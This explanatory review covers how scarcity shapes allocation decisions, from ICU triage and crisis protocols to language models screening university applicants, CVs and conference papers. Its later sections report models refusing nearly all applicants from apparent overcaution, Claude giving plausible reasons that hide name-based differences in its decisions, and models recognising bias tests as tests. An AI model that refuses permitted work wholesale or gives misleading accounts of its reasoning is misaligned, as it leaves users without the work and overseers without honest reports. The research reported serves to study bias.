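A study by Stelfox and colleagues in Calgary, Canada, provides stronger evidence that a lack of beds affects judgments about the patient. *Does space make waste?* (Mery and Kahn, 2013) reviews the study, which covered 3,494 hospital patients who suddenly got worse on an ordinary ward and needed an emergency team. When more than two ICU beds were free, 21.4 per cent of patients reached the ICU within two hours, compared with 11.6 per cent when none was free. The share whose doctors changed the goal of treatment to comfort rose from 8.5 to 14.9 per cent.

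The Calgary data give clearer evidence of a change in the goals of care than of a drop in admissions. After adjustment for differences between patients, doctors and hospitals, the goals of care were 90 per cent more likely to change when no beds were available (95 per cent confidence interval 25 to 188 per cent). The 33 per cent drop in admissions had a confidence interval that just included zero, but the trend across all levels of bed availability was statistically significant.

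Between 32 and 34 per cent of patients died in hospital, whatever the number of free beds. Mery and Kahn infer that for some patients intensive care would only have delayed death. The study may also have been unable to detect a modest benefit. If intensive care would have saved one in ten of the patients who missed out, mortality would have differed by about one percentage point. Mery and Kahn also caution that when beds were plentiful, some very sick patients may have gone straight to the ICU and never entered the study.

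Doctors often describe their own practice differently. In *Physicians' Acceptance of Triage Guidelines in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a Swiss interview study, every participant reported relying on futility, meaning that treatment would not help, rather than on distributive justice. They considered age only as a sign of a poor prognosis. One explained that a decision based on futility should not change with the resources available. These doctors had never completely run out of beds, so they had not had to apply this principle in the most severe shortage. In Calgary, and perhaps in France, the line between futile and worthwhile treatment moved with the supply of beds. That can still be a cut-off change, because a smaller expected benefit no longer justifies a bed. But if a doctor writes "too sick to benefit" without mentioning the shortage, anyone who reads only the note will mistake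 a rationing decision for a medical one.

Written reasons are incomplete in other ways. In *Age and grit in prioritising intensive care*, Svantesson, Jarl and colleagues (2025) studied decisions about older COVID-19 patients at three Swedish hospitals. Doctors gave an explicit reason for 88 per cent of documented decisions against intensive care but only 31 per cent of those in favour. Being 80 or over was the only factor that significantly predicted both refusal and a written reason. The researchers also recorded doctors discussing 34 patients, and the doctors often cited "grit" as a reason for admission. One patient called himself a fighter, for example, and another was expected to stay motivated to recover after weeks on a ventilator. Doctors seldom wrote such arguments in the medical records. The study did not compare times with more and fewer beds, and the patterns resembled those from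 before the pandemic, so it can't show that scarcity made age or grit more important.

### Where medical priority broke down

*Influence of political power, medical provincialism, and economic incentives* (Marshall, Schwenzer and colleagues, 1992) examined all 308 requests for admission over three months to a surgical ICU that had closed between two and six of its 16 beds for lack of nurses. As beds became scarcer, the patients admitted were less severely ill. Heart and chest surgery had 59 per cent of the admissions and the lowest refusal figure, 1.6 per cent. General surgery had the sickest patients but only 15 per cent of the admissions and the highest refusal figure, 10.4 per cent.

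The researchers blamed political power and the pursuit of income, along with surgeons' reluctance to use free beds in the hospital's other ICUs. The study covered a single unit, and a large programme of planned heart operations could lower the average severity of illness among its patients. But admission patterns did not change during the shortage, which suggests that scarcity didn't create the order of priority. The influential departments may already have come first, which would have had little effect on anyone else while there were enough beds. The New York study *Triage of Patients Consulted for ICU Admission During Times of ICU-Bed Shortage* also did not support the usual finding that doctors admit fewer and sicker patients when beds are short.

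The COVID-19 pandemic caused much larger shortages, but the evidence is harder to interpret because so much else changed. *Strain on Scarce Intensive Care Beds Drives Reduced Patient Volumes, Patient Selection* (Brinkman, de Keizer and colleagues, 2023) compared patients without COVID-19 in 71 Dutch ICUs during two pandemic years with all patients in 2018 and 2019. Admissions fell 27 per cent, from 164,737 to 120,393. The share of patients with a chronic illness fell from 40.6 to 36.5 per cent, while the share on a ventilator in the first day rose from 42.4 to 45.3 per cent.

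Dutch admissions fell by 24 per cent among low-risk patients, 29 per cent among those at middling risk and 25 per cent among those at highest risk. If doctors had been turning away the patients with least to gain, admissions should have fallen least in the middle group. The data can't separate patients whom doctors refused from those who stayed away or whose operations hospitals postponed. Some people with chronic lung disease will also have caught COVID-19 and so dropped out of the comparison.

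*Six-month post-intensive care outcomes during high and low bed occupancy* has a similar problem. Patients who entered intensive care when occupancy was high were younger than those who entered when it was low (median age 55 against 61), and were more likely to work full time (82 against 39 per cent) and to have a higher education qualification (63 against 47 per cent). A change in who fell ill could produce much of this pattern, even if doctors had not begun to favour people with more social advantages. COVID-19 patients made up 85 per cent of the high-occupancy group and 63 per cent of the low-occupancy group, and they were better educated and less frail than the other patients in the study.

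### What happened to the people refused

An earlier study of the same French referrals, *Refusal of ICU Admission Due to a Full Unit* (Robert, Reignier and colleagues, 2012), followed 193 patients whom doctors turned away only because there was no bed. Of these, 89 got in after a later request, 39 after the unit moved another patient out, and 65 never got in. Within 28 days, 30.1 per cent of the 193 had died, compared with 24.3 per cent of patients who got a bed at once.

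The difference amounts to about 11 deaths. With so few patients, chance could explain it, and it was not statistically significant after adjustment for age and illness. Patients admitted after a later request did have higher mortality than those admitted immediately, though the result was borderline at 28 days. The researchers concluded that delayed admission is associated with higher mortality, but an observational study can't establish that the delay caused the extra deaths.

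Together with the lack of extra deaths in the studies by Singer and by Strauss, this suggests that doctors can handle a moderate shortage without much measurable harm. Part of the reason is that, besides choosing between applicants, an ICU doctor can discharge someone early, find a bed elsewhere, or reconsider a refused patient the next day. Someone answering a yes-or-no question about one patient doesn't have these options.

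### Quotas that exist only in the decider's head

Some people behave as if they had a limit even when nobody has set one. *Daily Horizons* (Simonsohn and Gino, 2013) analysed more than 9,000 interviews with applicants to an MBA programme. Interviewers saw a few applicants a day and scored each one. When the earlier applicants that day had scored well, the next one tended to score worse. A rise of 0.75 points in the earlier applicants' average went with a drop of about 0.075 points in the next score. Simonsohn and Gino attribute this to *narrow bracketing*, in which an interviewer treats each day as a separate pool and tries to keep that day's scores close to the usual distribution. An interviewer who expects to recommend about half of all applicants becomes reluctant to recommend a fourth in a row, even though the four are competing with the whole year's applicants.

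*Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) proposes a different mechanism, the *gambler's fallacy*, which is the belief that chance evens out quickly, so that a coin that has just landed heads is due to land tails. A judge who thinks this way expects a weak case after a strong one and leans towards refusal before weighing the evidence. US asylum judges in the study were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse an applicant if they had approved the previous one. Loan officers in an experiment in India were up to 8 points more likely to refuse an application after approving one.

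A quota and a tendency to lean away from the previous decision both make an approval less likely after an approval, so they can produce nearly identical data. Suppose two reviewers each see six equally strong cases a day and normally approve half. One must approve exactly three a day and gives each remaining case an equal chance at the remaining approvals. The other has no quota but is 10 percentage points less likely than usual to approve a case after an approval, and 10 points more likely after a rejection.

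| Decisions so far that day | Chance of approval with a daily quota | Chance of approval with the gambler's fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Approve | 40% | 40% |
| Approve, refuse | 50% | 60% |
| Refuse, approve | 50% | 40% |
| Approve, approve, refuse | 33% | 60% |
| Approve, refuse, refuse, approve, approve | 0% | 40% |

A reviewer with a quota and a reviewer who commits the gambler's fallacy behave the same way after one approval. Their behavior differs when the order of decisions varies but the total number of approvals stays the same, because the first reviewer responds to how many approvals remain and the second to the most recent decision. The quota's effect should also grow towards the end of the day and disappear overnight.

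Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison by holding constant the share of recent cases that a person had approved. The latest decision still mattered, which favours the gambler's fallacy. They could not completely rule out a contrast effect, in which an average case looks worse after an excellent one. A loose quota, such as "about half of the last few", would also give more weight to recent decisions, so it would be hard to tell apart from the fallacy. Telling reviewers that they may approve everyone might help distinguish them, because it should remove an assumed quota but leave the gambler's fallacy in place.

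In both cases the cut-off moves from one applicant to the next, so a strong applicant who follows other strong ones may get a lower score than a slightly weaker applicant who follows weak ones. Each feature of the applicants still carries the same weight, although the result looks like a change of criteria to an observer who ignores the sequence.

### What people call fair and what they choose

Surveys remove many of the confounding factors in hospital records, because the researcher decides how the patients differ. In the survey by Keßler and Krumpal, 1,998 people from Europe and North America had to choose between two patients who needed the same ventilator. Respondents were 30 percentage points more likely to choose a patient with an 80 per cent chance of survival than one with a 20 per cent chance, and 28 points less likely to choose a 75-year-old than a 25-year-old. Having children raised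 a patient's probability of being chosen by 9 points, being vaccinated by 8 and doing volunteer work by 4. Neither disability nor already being on the ventilator made a significant difference.

The participants also rated the fairness of procedures from 1 to 6. They gave the highest average, 5.0, to choosing the patient with the best prognosis. They gave *sickest first* 4.2, although in their choices they had usually passed over the patient with the lower chance of survival. People who called *sickest first* fair did put somewhat less weight on survival when choosing. Still, someone who read only the ratings would expect the participants to help the worst off much more than they did.

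A lottery came last, with an average of 2.4. When the researchers offered a lottery as a third option, participants used it in 20 per cent of pairs, and 62 per cent of them used it at least once. Forced-choice questions therefore miss some cases in which people would prefer not to choose.

Krütli and colleagues (2016), in *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, found a different ranking of principles when they asked 1,267 people about donor organs, hospital beds in an epidemic and joint replacements. Lay people preferred *sickest first* and the waiting list. For organs, 84 per cent called *sickest first* fair and 70 per cent called the waiting list fair. General practitioners rated prognosis highest for organs, with 80 per cent calling it fair, but their ratings varied more between situations. Both groups rejected lotteries. In Keßler and Krumpal's survey, *first come, first served*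 scored only 3.3 out of 6, and the difference may be due to the different goods or the different samples. The form of the question may also matter, since people can find a principle fair in general but object to it when it means letting a particular patient die.

Neither survey varied the amount of scarcity, so neither shows whether a tighter limit changes people's principles. Ubel, DeKay and colleagues (1996) came closer in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis in a Setting of Budget Constraints*. They described a fixed budget for cancer screening that could pay for a cheap test for everyone, preventing 1,000 deaths, or a better test for half the population, preventing 1,100. Fifty-six per cent of prospective jurors, 53 per cent of medical ethicists and 41 per cent of experts in medical decision-making chose the cheap test. Saving the most lives conflicts with treating everyone alike only because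 the budget can't give everyone the better test, and many people gave up 100 lives to avoid excluding half the population. This departs from the simple rule of raising the cut-off, but it may reflect a commitment to equality they already had.

The strength of that commitment also depends on how the choice is presented, as Ubel, Baron and Asch found for transplants in *Preference for Equity as a Framing Effect* (2001). Even when the wording stays the same, people are not fully consistent. For *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked participants the same questions about who should get a kidney, repeating them in ten sessions over two weeks. On average, participants changed their answers to the controversial cases between 10 and 18 per cent of the time, and they did so more often when they found the decision difficult. So if a language model changes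 10 per cent of its answers when a researcher adds the word "scarce" to the prompt, the researcher needs to know how many it would change if the prompt stayed the same.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about how they make allocation decisions for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six expressed doubt about their judgments. Some participants awarded points for favourable facts, while others ignored most of the facts to make the choice manageable. Half used thresholds or other rules that did not give equal differences equal weight. If someone counts age only above 60, for example, their choice between a 25-year-old and a 50-year-old would wrongly suggest that they ignore age. Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common each method is, but they show why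 a single set of average weights may describe hardly anyone's reasoning.

### Written rules for a crisis

Hospitals can avoid some of this inconsistency by writing down their priorities before a disaster. These plans, called *crisis standards of care*, often deliberately change the criterion for allocating treatment. A patient who needs a ventilator usually gets the next one available, but during a crisis many plans rank patients by their predicted survival, because saving the most lives becomes more important when some patients will die for lack of a machine.

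There is little evidence on how well these rules work. *Guidelines for the Allocation of Critical Care Resources to Adults* (Nates, Sicoutris and Jayaprakash, 2026) reports the conclusions of a 21-member panel convened by the Society of Critical Care Medicine. The panel wanted to base its recommendations on evidence rather than expert opinion. It found too little evidence to say whether a formal triage tool is better than none, and made no recommendation on that or on whether to use clinicians' judgment instead of priority by time. It also made no recommendation for or against moving ICU patients to other hospitals or either of two ways of caring for them outside the ICU. Its only positive recommendation, a conditional one, was to involve palliative care early for patients at high risk of dying.

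A randomised trial of competing triage rules would be hard to defend, since patients would die under the worse rule. In *Simulating crisis triage*, Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead built a simulation using records of 2,365 patients on ventilators in a New York City hospital system during the first wave of COVID-19. The system had 263 ventilators before the pandemic. In the simulation, a crisis starts when patients need more than 95 per cent of the ventilators and ends after two consecutive days with spare ventilators.

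The researchers compare eight rules, including a lottery, *first come, first served* and protocols from several US states and Canada. Most of the rules start with a score from 0 to 24 for how badly a patient's organs are failing. Every simulated morning, the program assigns the available ventilators and, under some rules, takes ventilators away from patients who already have them. The researchers simulate the whole period 10,000 times for each rule.

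The protocols can treat the same patient very differently. The Canadian protocol puts a patient with the most severe class of heart failure in the lowest category, to receive a ventilator only if some are left over. The Maryland protocol adds four penalty points to this patient's score, and the Pennsylvania protocol adds them only if the patient is also frail. All three are meant to save lives, but they reflect different judgments about which illnesses should count against a patient.

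Walsh and colleagues have published their method but will report the final results in a separate paper, so the simulation does not yet support any rule. The results will depend on strong assumptions. Every patient in the records received a ventilator, so nobody knows who would have survived without one. The main analysis assumes that they would all have died, but the researchers also test versions in which 10 or 30 per cent of the actual survivors would have lived without a ventilator. They treat most missing organ measurements as normal, which can make patients with incomplete records look healthier and move them up the queue.

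### What to expect of a system trained on human text

A language model trained on human text might pick up some of these habits. If so, it would favour younger people and those with a good prognosis in forced choices, and it would avoid lotteries. When told that beds were short, it would refuse more patients and describe some of the extra refusals as medically necessary. If it judged several applicants in one conversation, it might also avoid approving too many in a row.

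These expectations could be wrong because text is a poor record of how people decide. It contains many ethical arguments and official guidelines, but few of the conversations in which a doctor argues for a patient by citing the patient's grit. The Swedish doctors explained most of their refusals but left most of their approvals unexplained, so a model that learned from such notes would see far more reasons to refuse than to approve. It would also learn from both lay people and professionals, who disagree about what is fair.

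Developers then train models further to be helpful and to avoid discrimination, which may lead a model to ignore age or recommend a lottery where most people would choose who gets the resource. Models also decide under different circumstances than people do. A doctor who refuses a patient can still see that patient on the ward the next morning and may find a bed by then. A model that gets each case in a new conversation can't keep a daily quota or react to a run of approvals unless the prompt includes its earlier decisions.

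## Experiments that tell a model how few can be approved

Unlike an emergency doctor, a language model can judge the same cases with and without a shortage. Two experiments from 2025 come close to testing how a shortage changes its decisions. Both kept the applicants the same, changed what the prompt said about selectivity, and had the model judge each applicant separately.

### University admission with a stated acceptance rate

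In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) generated 30,000 imaginary applicants to US universities. Each profile listed nine facts, including grades, a score on the SAT admissions test, extracurricular activities and a postcode. It also recorded whether the applicant would be the first in the family to attend university and whether they qualified for a fee waiver, which lets applicants from poor families apply for free. The researchers based the links between these facts on published data, so richer applicants tended to have higher test scores.

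Four small open-weight models (Gemma 2, Mistral 7B, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1) acted as admissions officers for 60 real institutions. Twenty of these accept fewer than 15 per cent of applicants, 20 accept between 15 and 30 per cent, and 20 accept between 30 and 50 per cent. The models considered 10,000 of the profiles for each institution. Both versions of the prompt named the institution. One also gave its selectivity band, for example "moderately selective" with an acceptance rate between 30 and 50 per cent, and the other gave its exact acceptance rate. The models had to answer only "admit" or "reject". Each model made 600,000 decisions with each prompt, for a total of 4.8 million.

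The models responded very differently to the same information. For the least selective universities, Gemma approved 74.2 per cent of applicants when the prompt gave the selectivity band and 33.3 per cent when it gave the exact acceptance rate. Mistral approved at least 40 per cent even for universities that accept fewer than 15 per cent, and giving it the exact rate made little difference. Qwen approved fewer than 15 per cent for the most selective universities and was slightly more lenient for the others when given the exact rate. Llama rejected nearly everyone under both prompts.

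Llama's refusals probably had little to do with the applicants. When Nghiem and colleagues asked the models to explain each decision in up to five sentences before giving it, Llama's approval rates rose to levels that suited each band. The researchers suspect that safety training had made Llama overcautious about giving admission decisions without an explanation.

Gemma strongly favoured disadvantaged applicants. When the prompt gave the exact rate, it approved 27 per cent of the most disadvantaged fifth at the most selective universities, among applicants in the top fifth academically. This was more than four times its approval rate for equally strong applicants from the most advantaged fifth. A higher cut-off alone can increase this ratio, as in the example of the two bell curves, so the ratio can't show on its own that the exact rate changed Gemma's priorities.

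Nghiem and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the decisions, which allows a better test. In simplified form, it is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … − c

Here p is the chance of approval, each x is a fact about the applicant, each w is the weight of that fact, and c is the strictness of the cut-off. The *odds* of approval are p / (1 − p), so a 20 per cent chance means odds of 0.25. If a prompt only makes the cut-off stricter, c rises by the same amount for everyone and the weights stay the same. The results give each weight as an *odds ratio*, e^w. An odds ratio of 2 for fee waivers means that a waiver doubles the odds of approval for an otherwise similar applicant.

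| | Gemma, band | Gemma, exact rate | Mistral, band | Mistral, exact rate | Qwen, band | Qwen, exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio: fee waiver | 2.25 | 4.15 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 1.86 | 1.59 |
| Odds ratio: first in family | 1.89 | 3.12 | 5.75 | 5.97 | 10.30 | 6.96 |
| Odds ratio: one academic step | 2.73 | 2.79 | 2.94 | 2.72 | 2.45 | 2.85 |
| Fee waiver, in academic steps | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
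| First in family, in academic steps | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

An academic step is a move from one fifth of the academic ranking to the next. The last two rows show an exchange rate between disadvantage and academic performance, calculated by dividing the logarithm of one odds ratio by that of another. For Gemma, a fee waiver was worth 0.8 of a step when the prompt gave the band and 1.4 steps when it gave the exact rate. The exchange rate is useful because it would stay the same if the model merely became more consistent, whereas the odds ratios would all rise together.

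Stating the exact rate therefore seems to have changed the models' criteria as well as their cut-offs. Gemma and Mistral gave more weight to fee waivers, and Qwen gave less. With so many decisions, chance can't explain the differences. The statistical model is simplified, though, and combines all three bands of university. If fee waivers matter more to Gemma for borderline applicants than for others, moving the cut-off could change the measured weight even if Gemma ranked applicants the same way.

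In Gemma and Mistral, approvals fell and the weight on disadvantage rose, while in Qwen approvals rose slightly and the weight fell. This might mean that telling a model to be stricter makes it give more weight to signs of hardship, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. Asking for explanations also changed the weights with the band held constant. In Gemma, the odds ratio for fee waivers rose from 2.25 to 3.67, while the one for being first in the family fell from 1.89 to 1.38. The weights may simply be sensitive to any change in the prompt.

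The experiment also has no condition without scarcity. Both prompts state a limit, and a name such as Harvard implies one anyway. The exact-rate prompt leaves out the words "highly selective", "selective" or "moderately selective". The experiment therefore compares two ways of describing the same shortage. An admissions office that switched from one description to the other would have no reason to expect its priorities to change.

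### Job interviews for the top 10 per cent

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) included a condition without a stated limit. They took more than 100 real CVs from IT workers and changed the names and pronouns, so that the same CV could appear to come from a Black or white man or woman. The models had to decide whether to interview each candidate. If a model approves a CV under one name and rejects it under another, the difference can't come from the candidate's qualifications.

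Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another told the model that discriminating in favour of historically disadvantaged groups was as unacceptable as discriminating against them. With these instructions and little other detail, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash approved Black and white candidates at nearly the same rate, with an average gap of about 1 percentage point or less.

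The researchers then added the employer's name, Meta, along with job locations and a description of its culture from the company's careers page. All three models now favoured Black candidates, by 7 to 9 points on average. Removing the passages about diversity from the description made little difference.

Next, the researchers asked the models to give one or two sentences of reasoning before the answer. Gemini's racial gap disappeared, and GPT-4o's shrank from 6.6 to 3.8 points. Claude's gap was also smaller, but the researchers had switched to an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the reasoning may not be the cause.

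Finally, they kept the company details and the reasoning and added a passage on selectivity. In it, they told the model that the job usually attracts more than 200 applications and that the company can interview only 10 people. They instructed it to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10 per cent of IT professionals, and warned that most solid candidates would be rejected. The racial gap came back in Gemini and grew in the other two models, to between 5 and 8 points.

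This passage combines three kinds of information. Ten interviews for 200 applicants is a capacity limit of 5 per cent. "The top 10 per cent of IT professionals" is a standard for the whole profession, which all of the applicants or none of them might meet. The warning about solid professionals is scarcity framing. The experiment can't show which of these had the effect, and together they don't give the model a single cut-off.

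With the selectivity passage, GPT-4o approved 20 per cent of candidates, Gemini 47 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62 per cent. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. Four open-weight models, given the same passage with details about General Motors instead of Meta, approved between 59 and 77 per cent. GPT-4o's rate ranged from 9 to 28 per cent depending on which anti-bias instruction accompanied the passage, although none of those instructions mentions how many people to approve.

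An employer using these models as they were could therefore end up with no interviews or well over 100. Each decision was separate, so no model could count the candidates it had already approved. The employer would get the right number by asking the model to score each candidate and taking the top 10, much as Cyberey and colleagues did.

### Whether a stricter cut-off can explain the gaps

The racial gap could have returned even if the models kept the same criteria. Without the selectivity passage, the three models approved between 80 and 87 per cent of candidates. If candidates' scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off that low falls in the lower tail, where few candidates are close enough to it for a small advantage to matter. As the cut-off moves towards the middle, more candidates are close to it, so the same advantage changes more decisions. The gap in percentage points can then grow even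 if the order of the candidates stays the same.

The bell-curve method estimates how much the gap should change. Without the passage, GPT-4o approved 77.9 per cent of white candidates and 81.8 per cent of Black candidates, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations in their distance from the cut-off. With the passage, it approved 17.7 per cent of white candidates. If the difference had stayed at 0.14, the model would have approved 21.5 per cent of Black candidates, a gap of 3.8 points. It approved 22.3 per cent, a gap of 4.6 points. The table gives the same calculation for each model, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. Positive numbers favour Black or female candidates.

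| Model and comparison | Gap without the passage | Gap expected from a stricter cut-off | Actual gap with the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, race | 2.7 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, race | 0.2 | 0.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o, race | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gender | −0.2 | −0.4 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, gender | 1.0 | 1.9 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o, gender | 3.8 | 3.5 | 7.8 |

A stricter cut-off is enough to explain GPT-4o's racial gap. The other five gaps are larger than that alone would produce, and each grew under all four anti-bias instructions. GPT-4o's racial gap grew under two of the instructions and shrank under the other two. The selectivity passage seems to have made race and gender count for more in most of these comparisons, even when the models were told to ignore them.

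The method assumes that a name shifts every candidate's score by the same amount, but a name may affect only middling CVs and not the very weak ones that a lenient model refuses. If so, the stricter cut-off revealed a preference the model already had.

Some of the other results support this explanation. When Gemini answered yes or no without giving reasons, the details about Meta alone cut its approval rate from 80 to 49 per cent. Its racial gap was 8.4 points, close to its gap with the selectivity passage, when it approved 47 per cent. GPT-4o's approval rate fell from 75 to 59 per cent with the details about Meta, and its gap rose from about 1 to 6.6 points. Large gaps appeared at middling approval rates even when the prompt stated no limit. Perhaps the models treated the name of a famous employer as a hint to be strict.

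But the approval rate doesn't fully explain the racial gap. The open-weight model Gemma 3 12B had a gap of about 10 points when it approved 53 per cent of candidates for Meta and about 5 points when it approved 59 per cent for General Motors with the selectivity passage. Karvonen and Marks analysed only the yes-or-no answers. To settle the question, a researcher would need to have each model score every CV with and without the passage and compare the two rankings.

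### Reasons that leave out race and gender

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, but found no mention of race or gender.

They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which can reason at length before it answers. To stop it rejecting everyone, they used a milder passage with 20 interviews instead of 10, and it approved 39 per cent of candidates. Approval rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. For 63 CVs, the decision depended on the name and pronouns, but this was not acknowledged in any of the explanations.

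In one case, the CV described a military IT specialist with about 20 years of experience. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, Claude wrote that the experience, engineering degree and leadership made the candidate worth interviewing, even though only 20 of more than 200 applicants could get an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, Claude listed much the same strengths but concluded that the dated CV format and lack of recent work at technology companies might keep the candidate out of the top 10 per cent. Both explanations mentioned the 20 places and raised the same concerns about format and military background. The shortage gave the model a plausible reason to reject Baker but did not stop it from accepting Williams.

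Someone reading only the second explanation would see a strict but reasonable decision. Only a comparison with the matched CV shows that the same standard did not apply to both candidates.

### Correcting the bias inside the model

Since the instructions did not reliably prevent bias, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the models' internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers while a model processed invented cases about Black and white people, then subtracted one group's average from the other's. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that roughly corresponds to race. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

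While the model screened the real CVs, the researchers moved its internal numbers along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. The model could still read the names, but its calculations no longer leaned towards either group along those directions. This reduced the average gaps to less than 2.5 points in the four open-weight models they tested, including in the test with the selectivity passage. The method worked even when the only clue to race was membership of a university's alumni network. It requires access to a model's internal numbers, so they could not use it on GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini.

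The correction reduced general ability slightly, lowering scores on a broad knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. It also moved the approval cut-off in some cases. With the selectivity passage, Gemma 3 12B approved 59 per cent of candidates before the correction and 74 per cent after. An employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to adjust for that change separately.

### Approvals without a stated limit

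Most tests of bias in approval decisions don't mention a limit. *Evaluating and mitigating discrimination in language model decisions* (2023), an influential example by Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, covers 70 important decisions in areas such as hiring and credit, and changes only the demographic details of the person. Simple instructions against discrimination greatly reduced the bias in that test. Karvonen and Marks reused one of those instructions and found that it no longer worked reliably when the prompt included more realistic details.

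In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models. They wrote short profiles of job candidates, loan applicants and patients, and made six versions of each, with names suggesting a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The models judged each version separately, giving a yes-or-no decision and a score. The researchers describe no capacity limit. They collected 7,909 decisions from three commercial models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and the small open-weight Llama 3.1 8B.

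The researchers also corrected a mistake in an earlier draft. They had compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores across the six names with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of bias. But for random numbers that follow a bell curve, the gap between the highest and lowest of six is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two, so nearly all of the apparent bias came from comparing six numbers with two. A researcher who compares several groups with and without a capacity limit could make the same mistake.

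After the correction, the researchers tested 34 combinations of model, type of decision and prompt style. They found consistent differences between the groups in four, all in hiring and none in lending or medical triage. White men's names had the lowest average score in each of the four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. Sonnet had the largest difference in decisions, approving 50 per cent of candidates with white men's names and 65 per cent of those with Black women's names. This fails the four-fifths test, but the sample contained only 24 profiles.

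Morla and colleagues did not tell the models to be selective, but they found a preference in the same direction as Karvonen and Marks did. A stated limit may make the preference larger or easier to see, but the preference can appear without one.

The preference does not hold for all models, either. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) asked 14 models whether to invite candidates to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of applications for each model. The direction of racial bias reversed between older and newer generations of models. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. When the models rated applicants one at a time, they still favoured minority applicants, but by about half as much as an earlier study of charitable aid found. The models also nearly always recognised an obvious test of bias as a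 test, so their answers may not show how they would treat real applicants.

The two experiments that varied a stated limit used models that are now well out of date, so their exact gaps and approval rates are weak evidence about current models. A brief search found no 2026 study that repeats either experiment on current models, though one may exist. The difficulty of choosing a cut-off without seeing the other applicants is more likely to remain, because a more capable model still lacks that information.

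### Acceptance rates in peer review

Scientific conferences face the same problem. They receive thousands of papers, accept a limited share, and traditionally ask reviewers to score each paper separately. When researchers tested language models as reviewers, some were very lenient.

*From Replication to Redesign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early study in which ChatGPT recommended accepting 1,243 of 1,558 papers, or 79.8 per cent. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports similar leniency in GPT-5-mini, which gave 1,441 papers submitted to two leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, an average of 6.86 out of 10, compared with 5.70 from human reviewers. The researchers had asked GPT-5-mini to be critical and had given it an example of a paper at each score.

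GPT-5-mini gave 479 of 500 papers that ICLR had rejected a score of 5 or higher, the researchers' threshold for acceptance. They chose this lenient threshold because about 95 per cent of the papers accepted for ordinary presentation had human scores that high. Many rejected papers may have had them too. GPT-5-mini inflated the scores of weak papers more than those of strong ones, so subtracting a point from every score would not correct the inflation.

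Zhu and colleagues also told the model to act as the most critical reviewer on a top committee and to assume that most submissions were mediocre or flawed. This is close to scarcity framing because it implies that few papers deserve to be accepted, without saying how many.

| Instructions to GPT-5-mini | Papers scored 3 | Papers scored 5 | Papers scored 6 | Papers scored 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
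| Example papers provided | 3% | 15% | 32% | 50% |
| No example papers | 1% | 2% | 31% | 66% |
| Tough instruction | 7% | 13% | 73% | 7% |

The instruction's effect depends on the score a conference requires for acceptance. If it accepted papers with a score of 8, the tough instruction would cut the acceptance rate from 50 to 7 per cent. If it accepted all papers scoring 6 or higher, the rate would fall only from 82 to 80 per cent.

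The tough instruction also produced a large tie. Suppose the conference has room for 30 per cent of the papers. It would accept the 7 per cent that scored 8, then have to choose fewer than a third of the papers that scored 6, with no basis in the model's scores for choosing among them. The percentages also don't show whether the papers that scored 8 under the tough instruction were among those that had scored 8 before, so we can't use them to tell a change in cut-off from a change in criterion.

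Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem of leniency by taking the acceptance rate out of the model's hands. They showed GPT-4o mini two papers at a time from the 7,158 submitted to ICLR in 2024 and asked which was better. They then used a standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, to turn the answers into a ranking. It gives each paper i a quality score βᵢ and assumes that the chance of paper i beating paper j is:

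e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

The method finds the scores that best fit the comparisons, and it produced a useful ranking from less than 2 per cent of all possible pairs. The researchers accepted papers from the top of the ranking until they matched the conference's actual acceptance rate of about 31 per cent. The model could not affect the number of acceptances, however lenient it might have been with single papers.

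The papers this system accepted averaged 20.0 citations, compared with 19.4 for those the human reviewers accepted and 8.6 for a random selection. When the same model scored each paper separately, the accepted papers averaged only 11.4 citations, because most of the scores were 6 or 7. The ranking's advantage may come partly from using more judgments. It needed around 100,000 comparisons to do well, while the scoring system used three reviews and a summary for each paper. With only about 1,000 comparisons, the ranking was hardly better than chance.

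Even with a fixed acceptance rate, the model accepted 41 per cent of the papers that human reviewers had accepted, only 10 percentage points more than a random selection of the same size would have. Human reviewers don't agree closely with each other either. In an experiment at NeurIPS in 2021, a second committee accepted 48 per cent of the papers that the first had accepted.

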